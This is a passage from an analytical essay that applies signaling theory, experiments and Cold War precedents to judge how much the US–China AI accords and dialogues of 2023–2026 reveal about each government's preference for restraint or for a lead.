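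A government can promise restraint only to the extent that it controls the laboratories in its country, and CSET warned that companies' interests may diverge from those of their home governments. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that combined public and private actions can be a powerful source of costly signals. A promise from Washington would be more credible if the leading American laboratories had already changed their plans to fit it.

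Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied signaling theory to AI companies. She argued that a statement of commitment to ethical behaviour signals ethical intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from those that don't. She also noted that companies can send cheap signals without changing much, while costly ones may be incompatible with competitive success. Governments that fear falling behind have much the same problem.

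### Why reassurance costs honest governments too

Much of the theory of costly signals concerns *resolve*, the willingness to fight over something. Reassurance matters most in a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Two governments are in a security dilemma if they race because they distrust each other, though both would prefer restraint. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, calls uncertainty about motives an essential component of this dilemma.

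*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) recounts several ways that Glaser and others have proposed for a state to reveal peaceful motives. It can cut its forces, pass up easy opportunities to expand, or buy weapons that are useful mainly for defence. Glaser writes that it may also be able to send such signals through international organizations. These steps hurt an aggressive state most, because they reduce its ability to attack.

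Costly signals usually hurt a peaceful state as well as an aggressive one. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show that it wants only security. It can avoid this only if offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, aggressive states buy defensive weapons too, and a peaceful state has to make larger concessions to distinguish itself from them.

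Signals of resolve are often less costly for states that intend to follow through. A state that intends to fight needs the weapons it buys to show its resolve, and it never incurs the audience cost of backing down. Yoder finds few signals of reassurance that are similarly less costly for sincere states. A state that reduces its forces is more exposed both to the rival it wants to reassure and to third parties. An American limit on frontier AI would likewise expose the United States to any other country that kept developing it, whatever China did.

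Audience costs also work less well for promises of restraint. Hawkish voters may forgive a leader who breaks a promise to a rival, or even approve. Yoder cites experiments in which assurances produced weaker audience costs than threats did, or none at all. Allies could punish the leader instead, but only if they wanted the promise kept and could loosen their ties without too much harm to themselves. Yoder reports Fearon's view that hand-tying suits short crises better than long relationships, because leaders and circumstances change.

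Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if it favours the receiver, since otherwise an aggressive state would sign to improve its own position. Suppose a proposed limit on computing power lay just above what Chinese laboratories could use and far below what American ones could. China's acceptance would reveal little, because even a China that wanted to lead would welcome a rule that held the United States back. An American offer of the same limit would reveal much more, but it would endanger the United States if China cheated.

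### How large the first step must be

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, conclude from these costs that reassurance is practically impossible. They argue that any friendly step is either too dangerous for a peaceful state to take or safe enough for an aggressive one to copy. Kydd (2000) answered in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

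Yoder and Haynes present a version of Kydd's model in which the two types have the same preferences as restraint-preferring and lead-preferring governments. The types' payoffs, relabelled for AI, are as follows.

| Outcome | Restraint-preferring | Lead-preferring |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other side restrains | 1 | 2 |
| Neither restrains | 0 | 0 |
| Only this government restrains | −1 | −1 |

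Restraint-preferring and lead-preferring governments lose the same amount if they restrain alone. But only a lead-preferring government gives up something by not exploiting the other side's restraint, so a restraint-preferring government is always more willing to risk restraint.

Each government decides whether to exercise restraint, sees what the other did, and then decides again. The stakes of the first choice can be larger or smaller than those of the second. Suppose each government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other prefers restraint, and both treat restraint in the first round as proof that the other prefers it.

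In the first case, the two rounds matter equally. A restraint-preferring government that restrains in the first round has a 30% chance of getting 2 and a 70% chance of getting −1, which averages −0.1. It also has a 30% chance of mutual restraint in the second round, which adds 0.6 on average, for a total of 0.5. Racing would bring it only 0.3, so it restrains. A lead-preferring government can expect 0.6 from racing at once. If it restrained to win trust, it would lose 0.4 on average in the first round and gain 0.6 by betraying that trust in the second, for a total of 0.2. It therefore races, which reveals its preference.

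| First-round stakes, relative to the second | Restraint-preferring: restrain / race | Lead-preferring: restrain / race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 / 0.09 | 0.48 / 0.18 | A lead-preferring government would copy the restraint |
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.60 | Restraint reveals the type |
| 2 | 0.40 / 0.60 | −0.20 / 1.20 | Neither type restrains |

If *t* is the initial chance that the other side is restraint-preferring and *α* is the relative size of the first-round stakes, some algebra with these payoffs shows that restraint separates the types when

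2*t* < *α* < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*),

provided that *t* is below one half. With *t* at 0.30, the first-round stakes must lie between 0.6 and 1.5. With *t* at 0.10, they must lie between 0.20 and 0.25.

Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's conclusion that peaceful states can find suitable signals however little they trust each other at first. The formula supports this, since the upper limit is always above the lower one. But the gap is very narrow when trust is low, and no government can measure the stakes of an AI agreement to within a few percent. It may be no surprise that Yoder and Haynes's laboratory subjects cooperated less often than the model predicts.

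The lower limit matters most for the AI accords. A promise to hold talks puts almost nothing at stake, so a government that prefers a lead can make it, keep it and wait. The limit also rises with the value of what can be gained later. If both governments expect much more powerful AI in a few years, one that prefers a lead may make even a fairly large concession today to win its rival's trust, because the later gain would be worth more.

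### What signing, refusing and paying tell an observer

Real signals rarely separate the types perfectly, because governments misjudge costs and act for reasons unrelated to their type. The rule from the used-car example, called Bayes' rule, covers these cases too.

Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.30 to a government preferring restraint over a lead. Suppose also that a restraint-preferring government would sign a cheap accord with probability 0.98, and a lead-preferring one with probability 0.95. For a costly step, such as a long and verifiable pause, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.05. If the government takes the costly step, the likelihood ratio of 12 raises the observer's odds that it prefers restraint from 3:7 to 36:7, a probability of about 0.84. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for China or the United States.

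| What the government does | Probability if restraint-preferring | Probability if lead-preferring | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the cheap accord | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Refuses the cheap accord | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Takes the costly step | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Does not take the costly step | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Signing barely changes the observer's belief that the government prefers restraint, while refusing halves it. The asymmetry arises because about 96% of governments, across both types, would sign. Even if every restraint-preferring government signed and the 4% who refused were all lead-preferring, belief after a signature could rise only from 0.30 to 0.30/0.96, or about 0.31.

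Signing more accords adds little evidence. If a government signed eight such accords and each counted as separate evidence, belief would rise only from 0.30 to about 0.35. The actual rise would be smaller, because whatever led the government to sign one accord probably led it to sign the next.

The figure for refusal is much less reliable than the one for signing because it depends on the ratio of two small numbers. If a government that prefers restraint would refuse 4% of the time instead of 2%, perhaps because of a quarrel over Taiwan, a refusal would lower an observer's belief that the government prefers restraint only to about 0.26. An observer would need to know why a government refused before drawing a strong conclusion.

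The last row shows that not taking the costly step is also evidence, about as strong in this example as refusing the accord. It would be weaker evidence if the step were more dangerous for a government that prefers restraint. If such a government would take the step only 10% of the time, not seeing it would lower the belief that the government prefers restraint from 0.30 to about 0.29. The absence of costly signals between Washington and Beijing could therefore mean that both governments want the lead, or that proving otherwise is too dangerous for either of them.

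### The argument against reading much into the accords

The theory leads to a simple argument about the US–China accords:

1. An action reveals a government's type only to the extent that one type is more likely than the other to take it.
2. The AI accords cost either type almost nothing.
3. Either type gains something by signing them.
4. Both types would therefore sign with nearly the same probability, so a signature reveals little.

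The opening premise follows from Bayes' rule, and nothing in the history of the accords could refute it. The claims about costs and gains are empirical and could be true for some accords and false for others.

Some theory supports the claim that both types gain. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which a state rewards cooperation and punishes its absence. This gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, so cooperation becomes a less credible sign of good intentions. Washington and Beijing face the same trade-off. The more each rewards the other for signing, with a warmer relationship or progress on trade, the less the signature reveals about the other's intentions.

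The claim about costs is easier to attack. A president who signs an accord with a rival may be criticized at home for weakness, and an official who negotiates one spends time and influence on it. These costs are real, but they make an accord informative only if they fall more heavily on a government that prefers a lead in AI, and it isn't obvious that they do. An American president would face much the same criticism from hawks in Congress whatever the administration privately wanted.

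A more promising objection is that an accord could partly constrain its signatories later, for instance if officials, companies or allies began to rely on it. A government that intended to break the accord would then have a reason not to sign. Yet a constraint can also work without revealing a signatory's preferences. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signaling as alternative ways for institutions to influence states. If the penalty for breaking an agreement is high enough and the agreement is still attractive, even a government that prefers a lead may sign it and comply.

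### A cost on the right issue

An accord could also be costly, and more costly for one type of government than another, yet provide little information about frontier AI. Spence remarked that education may distinguish good workers from poor ones in some jobs but not in others, because the ability that makes study easier may be irrelevant to the work. Similarly, an expensive trade concession might show only that a government values trade. If both types would make that concession with probability 0.60, an observer who starts at 0.30 should remain at 0.30, however much the concession cost.

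Kydd suggested in later work that cooperation on a trade treaty could build enough trust for a security treaty. Yoder, who quotes the passage, objects that two states can have compatible goals on one issue and incompatible goals on another. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere. The quarrels were a poor guide to American aims elsewhere, and once they were settled in America's favour, the two countries' goals turned out to be largely compatible.

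Yoder sees a similar ambiguity in China's efforts to control the South China Sea. China may want natural resources there, regional military power or control of shipping, or it may regard the area as part of its national identity. Some of these motives give the United States much more reason to worry than others, and a government with threatening aims has an incentive to claim harmless ones. Similarly, a government building enormous data centres for AI could say that they were for medicine and economic growth, which might be true but incomplete.

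Some information may carry over between issues. If a government that prefers restraint would make the trade concession with probability 0.60, and one that does not would make it with probability 0.50, seeing the concession would raise the belief that the government prefers restraint from 0.30 to about 0.34. But a step that limits frontier AI itself is much more likely to separate the two types, because they disagree about what it gives up.

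For each accord, the evidence must show what signing required of the two governments, what each stood to gain, and whether the accord dealt with frontier AI or only something near it. Signs of reluctance are especially useful. If a government delayed for months, fought over the wording or gave up something it had previously insisted on, it probably conceded more by signing than the text suggests. The next question is whether a government with the opposite preference would have fought harder.

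## What experiments, archives and Cold War accords show about signals

Signaling theory assumes that people work out one another's incentives and draw the right conclusions. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments with paid volunteers, in surveys and against the secret papers of past governments. They found that people often believe costless statements more than they should under the theory, and sometimes overlook costly signals.

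### Promises in the stag hunt

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag is uninformative because a hunter would make it whether or not she planned to keep it. Two experiments tested this and got very different results.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, recruited 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one player marked on a form which of two moves they intended to make, and then both players chose. If both cooperated, each got 90 points, and if both played safe, each got 70. If only one cooperated, the other got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version.

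Both players cooperated in 16% of pairings without messages and in 86% with them. Senders promised to cooperate 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. Cutting the payoff for cooperating alone from 50 to 0 made almost no difference, although it meant a player had to be 87.5% sure, rather than 67%, that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile.

Clark, Kay and Sefton ran the experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* with 160 people in Manchester. In their Aumann-type game, both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer. Messages raised mutual cooperation only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Both players promised to cooperate on 130 occasions, and both kept their word on 32 of them.

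Some of the Manchester players played a slightly different game, in which playing safe brought 800 points whatever the partner did. A player who meant to play safe therefore had no reason to mislead the partner. In this version, messages raised mutual cooperation from 2% to 70%, and pairs who had both promised to cooperate did so 137 times out of 148. The contrast supports Aumann's explanation of when people discount a promise.

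Payoffs don't explain why promises worked so much better in Barcelona, because Charness reran the experiment with the payoffs of the Manchester game and still found 84% mutual cooperation. The experiments also differed in their messages, which came from one player on paper in Barcelona and from both players on a screen in Manchester. But messages from both players can work better than messages from one. Charness reports an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, using a game like the one with the guaranteed 800 points, in which cooperation reached 53% when one player sent a message and 90% when both did.

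Another possibility is that the two groups of students had different expectations of their partners. Cooperating under the Manchester payoffs also requires 87.5% confidence in the partner. In the Barcelona rerun, senders kept 89% of their promises, just enough to justify cooperating. In Manchester, players who had exchanged promises cooperated only half the time, so the best response was to play safe. Each group behaved sensibly given how its own members behaved, which is how either trust or distrust in promises can sustain itself.

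Charness also had senders choose their move before they wrote the message. Mutual cooperation fell to 38%, and only 57% of the senders who promised cooperation had chosen it. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time and two almost never did. A government that has funded its next generation of AI models before its diplomats speak is closer to this version of the game.

All these players knew each other's payoffs, whereas an observer of the AI accords does not know what either government wants. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, which allows a rough comparison. Players in the stag hunt ranked the outcomes as a government that prefers restraint does, and players in the prisoner's dilemma ranked them as one that prefers a lead does. Suppose an observer cannot tell which game a sender is playing and initially gives the stag hunt a 30% chance. The last column below shows how likely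 the observer should think the stag hunt is after seeing the sender's signal.

| What the sender did | In the stag hunt | In the prisoner's dilemma | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate | 95% | 79% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Actually cooperated | 91% | 10% | 9 | 80% |

The action is much stronger evidence than the promise. Both ratios would probably be lower in real diplomacy. Senders in the prisoner's dilemma faced partners who knew the payoffs and could see through a sender's deception. A sender whose partner could mistake it for a stag hunt player would have more to gain from a false promise, and perhaps from some early cooperation too.

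*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared the effect of messages with that of seeing a partner's action in the previous round. Messages worked better than seeing past actions when the game's payoffs gave players a reason to believe them, and worse when the payoffs did not.

### Does paying more make a signal more believable?

Quek tested his four kinds of costly signal by surveying 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that an imaginary Country X had threatened war over territory, and that its threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each average below comes from roughly 140 people.

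| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High-cost threats were more credible than free ones, except with installment costs, where the difference could easily be chance. A low cost helped only if X could recover it by keeping its word. With the other three types of cost, low-cost threats scored slightly below free ones, though these gaps could also be chance. Quek notes a possible reason that Fearon had suggested earlier, which is that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a bigger one. If the same holds for restraint, a government that delayed a minor AI model by a few weeks might gain no more trust than one that only praised caution.

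People's ratings of a threat may differ from what they do when they face one. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had people play signaling games for money. Players he had assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, so payment was evidence of resolve. But recipients were just as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. After a free threat, 51% backed down in the online version and 56% in a laboratory version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) also found that costless threats could substantially change behaviour, in a game where one player tries to keep rivals out.

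Threats may be easier to believe than reassurance. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some asymmetry is rational, since hostile states gain from looking friendly. Still, the result suggests that a government offering restraint may have to sacrifice more than the theory requires before the public in the other country believes it.

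### How leaders and intelligence services judged adversaries

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) studies people who ran foreign policy, rather than survey respondents, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It covers British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

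Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Under the *capabilities thesis*, they look at changes in the adversary's military strength. Under the *behaviour thesis*, they look at costly actions such as invasions, withdrawals and binding treaties. Under her own *selective attention thesis*, people in the same government look at different evidence. Leaders notice what fits their existing beliefs and what is vivid, above all their own impressions of the adversary's leaders. Intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring, which is usually weapons and troops.

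The records fit the selective attention thesis best. In September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Adolf Hitler with the impression that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain kept this view until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March, breaking assurances Hitler had given him personally.

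Carter believed that he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna in June 1979. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything else had during his presidency, partly because he felt that Brezhnev had deceived him. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as an aberration with mainly defensive motives. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had decided well before the invasion that the Soviet Union was expansionist. The three men drew different lessons from the same costly act.

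Their four summits did much to build Reagan's trust in the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some received exit permits. Moscow gave up very little by issuing the permits, yet Reagan counted them among the "real deeds" he was finally seeing.

Intelligence services based their estimates on different evidence. In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American agencies disagreed about Soviet aims in the late 1970s, but all of them argued from Soviet military strength. Their reasoning was partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces and then inferred intentions from those forces. The agencies did not revise their view of Gorbachev's aims until mid-1989, about a year after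 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, did.

Yarhi-Milo accepts that costly signals can matter, since invasions and withdrawals did change some leaders' minds. She does not try to establish which observers were right. All three of her cases concern Western democracies judging undemocratic governments, so they are a better guide to how Washington may read Beijing than to the reverse.

Her findings do rule out the claim that governments simply ignore cheap summit pledges, since private assurances influenced both Chamberlain and Reagan. But a leader's belief in a pledge does not show that the belief was justified. Chamberlain should have inferred little from Hitler's assurances, because Hitler had every reason to give them if he was planning further conquests. The receiver's reaction cannot make a pledge more informative, and rewarding a pledge with trust can make later pledges less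 informative.

It is just as possible to make the opposite mistake and dismiss an informative signal. Quek's receivers ignored payments that distinguished resolved senders from bluffers, and American intelligence estimates long dismissed costly Soviet concessions as tactics. If the pattern holds for AI, Trump may rely on his impression of Xi, while analysts in both countries count chips and data centres. An accord could then change a president's mind without changing any intelligence estimate, and neither response would establish how much the accord revealed.

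### Three Cold War accords that cost little to sign

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. Observers could learn little from the agreement about Soviet or American aims, because even a government bent on expansion would want to avoid an accidental nuclear war. The hotline was not a sign that Moscow would accept fewer weapons, and the Soviet Union expanded its force of intercontinental missiles from about a hundred to more than a thousand by 1970.

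The hotline was nonetheless useful. The two governments used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when their fleets were close to each other in the Mediterranean, and later modernized it. It served its purpose without either side having to change its aims, and the AI incident channel agreed in 2026 may do the same.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had larger consequences, most of which its Soviet signatories did not intend. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed it, though it was not a legally binding treaty. Soviet leaders accepted passages on human rights to get the West to accept the borders that had emerged from the Second World War. Everyone already knew that Moscow valued those borders, and its signature confirmed this. But the signature was not evidence that Moscow meant to respect human rights, since a government that planned to disregard those passages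 could sign them just as easily.

In 1976, Soviet dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to report violations of the Helsinki Final Act, and the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 appealed to the Act the following year. The Soviet authorities jailed or exiled many of the Moscow group's members, and it disbanded in 1982. But Western governments raised such cases at the Act's review conferences, and the dissident movements outlived the arrests. The effect of this pressure on the fall of communism is hard to separate from the effects of economic decline and Gorbachev's decisions. The Act mattered mainly because dissidents used it against their own governments, which had signed it. A vague AI accord could have a similar effect only if engineers, journalists or other governments could find out about violations and were free to complain.

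The third accord is closest in form to the recent statements on AI. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration didn't require either side to give up a weapon, and Reagan had already used almost the same words in his 1984 State of the Union address. A Soviet government that hoped to dominate Europe without a nuclear war could have agreed just as readily.

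The statement did not persuade Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. According to Yarhi-Milo, Reagan said publicly and privately in December 1985 that Gorbachev was still committed to traditional Soviet goals. In 1986 he was beginning to see a better attitude in Gorbachev's policies but said he "had no illusions" about Soviet intentions. The summit probably mattered more for starting a personal relationship than for the sentence it produced. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated that sentence in a statement in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

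### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy missiles, visited its bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory there.

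These terms would have deterred many governments with aggressive plans. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, lost weapons that threatened Western Europe, and let foreign inspectors into some of its most secret sites. An aggressive Soviet government might still have had reasons to sign, since the treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. American intelligence analysts at the time explained Soviet arms control policy as an attempt to slow Western weapons programmes while the Soviet economy recovered. The treaty therefore deserved a much higher likelihood ratio than the Geneva statement, but it did not prove that the Soviet government had no aggressive plans.

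American officials interpreted it very differently. Soviet acceptance of the American terms was a major reason Reagan and Shultz began to reassess Gorbachev during 1987, but they became convinced only in 1988, when Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Caspar Weinberger, who was secretary of defense until November 1987, acknowledged that Gorbachev had conceded exactly the treaty Reagan wanted, but denied that this showed the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". The intelligence agencies judged that the treaty did not reduce the Soviet Union's ability to wage a nuclear war.

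Information a government reveals about itself can also go out of date. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. That is weak evidence of whether Gorbachev was sincere in 1987, but a rival that relies on a costly signal for decades is assuming that later leaders will want the same things as the leader who sent it.

### Do small steps build trust?

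The Cold War seems encouraging for AI, because cheap accords came first and costly ones followed. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar strategy in 1962. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps, carries them out on schedule and invites the other to respond, while keeping enough force to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the steps grow larger.

Events soon seemed to support him. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Helsinki process was a slower example. In the Final Act, states were asked to give notice of large military manoeuvres. In 1986, the same states agreed in Stockholm to let one another inspect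 manoeuvres on site, and the INF Treaty, with its far more intrusive inspections, followed a year later.

One counterexample is Gorbachev's halt to Soviet nuclear tests, which began in August 1985 and lasted a year and a half. The United States declined to join, partly because American officials believed the Soviet Union had rushed through tests beforehand, and Moscow resumed testing in February 1987. A government that paused AI training just after finishing a powerful model would face the same suspicion.

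Several small steps can together shift belief a lot if each one is somewhat informative. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that a government prefers restraint, and the government takes five steps, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the steps count as separate evidence, belief rises to about 76%. But a government that plans to betray its rival at the sixth step has a reason to take the first five. If every such government does so, the five steps together have a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief stays at 30%.

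A series of steps must therefore also meet Kydd's requirement of putting enough at stake to deter untrustworthy governments. Osgood's plan can meet it because its steps grow, so a government with other aims should drop out at some point. Easy steps may still help in practical ways, for instance by letting officials practise inspecting something harmless before they have to inspect something secret.

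Another objection is that people choose their examples from the accords that come to mind, which are often the ones that preceded something important. Few people now recall the Basic Principles that President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, which rejected attempts by either side to gain advantage at the other's expense. Yarhi-Milo counts 26 conflicts in which the Soviet Union intervened between 1975 and 1980, mostly covertly or at a low level. By 1978, Brzezinski was telling Carter that in one view the Soviets had "stomped all over the code of détente".

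A handful of famous cases is not enough to estimate how often cheap accords lead to costly ones, because historians may remember some outcomes more than others. Suppose rivals sign 100 cheap accords, and costly agreements follow 10 of them. If historians remember all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 others, costly agreements will have followed two-thirds of the remembered accords, although the true rate is one in ten. The bias could also run in the other direction, because memory can favour spectacular failures, such as the declaration of September 1938 in which Hitler and Chamberlain expressed their peoples' wish never to go to war with each other again.

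Even a complete list would not show that the cheap accords caused the costly ones. The hotline and the test ban followed a crisis that had frightened both governments, and the governments might have agreed to the ban without the hotline. To estimate what cheap accords contribute, researchers would have to compare rivals who signed them with similar rivals who did not. For the United States and China, the closest available comparison is between their early accords and what the two governments did next.

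## The Woodside agreement to hold talks and the dialogues that followed

An agreement to talk obliges a government to send officials to a meeting. The government still decides what they say there and whether they return. Biden and Xi made such an agreement at Woodside in November 2023, and Trump and Xi made another in 2026. In theory, these agreements should hardly change an observer's view of either government, unless attending is a costlier signal than it seems or the officials reveal something during the talks.

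### From Woodside to Geneva

The two governments' readouts of Woodside were brief on AI and consistent with each other. The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. The Chinese summary listed government talks on AI among several areas for dialogue, along with counter-narcotics work and military contacts. A few days before the summit, the South China Morning Post had reported that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Neither readout contains such a pledge. A narrower statement about nuclear weapons followed a year later in Lima.

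The two governments took six months to arrange one meeting, which was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. American officials had told reporters that US technology policy was not up for negotiation, so the United States risked very little by attending.

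The delegations traded complaints about misuse and restrictions, and explained how their governments approached AI risk. The Chinese delegation also argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no date for another meeting.

Neither government announced a second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025, although Chinese officials spoke in August 2024 of holding one at a suitable time. In Lima that November, the two presidents called for continued use of their diplomatic, military and commercial channels, according to the White House. The long gap after Geneva is only slight evidence that neither government was in a hurry to bargain over restraint, because the approaching American election gave both another reason to wait.

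### The dialogue moves to the trade talks

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue, but the White House left it out of its fact sheet. The White House did include two other new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which it called the cornerstone of the agreement. Perhaps the administration saw little political benefit in publicizing AI talks with China, or perhaps the two sides had settled too little to publicize. Two months later, they had still announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

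In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that fear of cyberattacks had helped revive the talks. She attributed part of the momentum to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access, but then began to worry that American firms would hold powerful cyber tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expected Beijing to speed up its work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because it saw them as a chance to leap ahead.

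Lee's account makes China's interest in talks believable, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese government hopes to stop together with the United States or to overtake it. A country that fears its rival's tools wants warning of them in either case.

On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's economic talks with the United States. China's commerce ministry later announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier, so this was the first dialogue only under that mechanism.

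Bessent told CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped to start work on protocols so that both sides would share a view of the main risks, such as agents that escape control and non-state actors in cyberspace (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Bessent also said that AI laboratories must answer for what their agents do and could slow their research at any time. That position makes companies responsible for slowing down and does not commit the government to any action.

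The change of negotiators probably makes the dialogue more useful, because a treasury secretary and a vice-premier can settle more than the officials who met in Geneva. But it also makes the dialogue harder to interpret. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September summit extended a trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, by two months. The leaders also agreed to keep working on tariff cuts covering roughly $30 billion of goods. A government that wanted these trade concessions had a reason to cooperate on AI, whatever it thought of restraint.

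### Two texts for one dialogue

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
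| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The passages match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. But "exchange views" doesn't commit either government to a conclusion. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese government still called it AI in its own text. The name hardly matters, but the difference shows how easily two governments can give conflicting accounts of an agreement when they don't sign a common document.

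American officials spoke more bluntly about the limits of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). He was objecting to worldwide control of the technology, which leaves room for a limit that two countries set between themselves. Trump addressed restraint more directly, saying around the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz reported that Trump had also called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. Like Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen, these remarks are modest evidence of a lead-preferring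 government.

Each government had also treated calls for restraint as a trick. Shortly before the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI and argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. A government that prefers a lead might react this way to protect its lead, but so might one that prefers restraint, out of the distrust that dialogue is supposed to ease.

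### What happened in November

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

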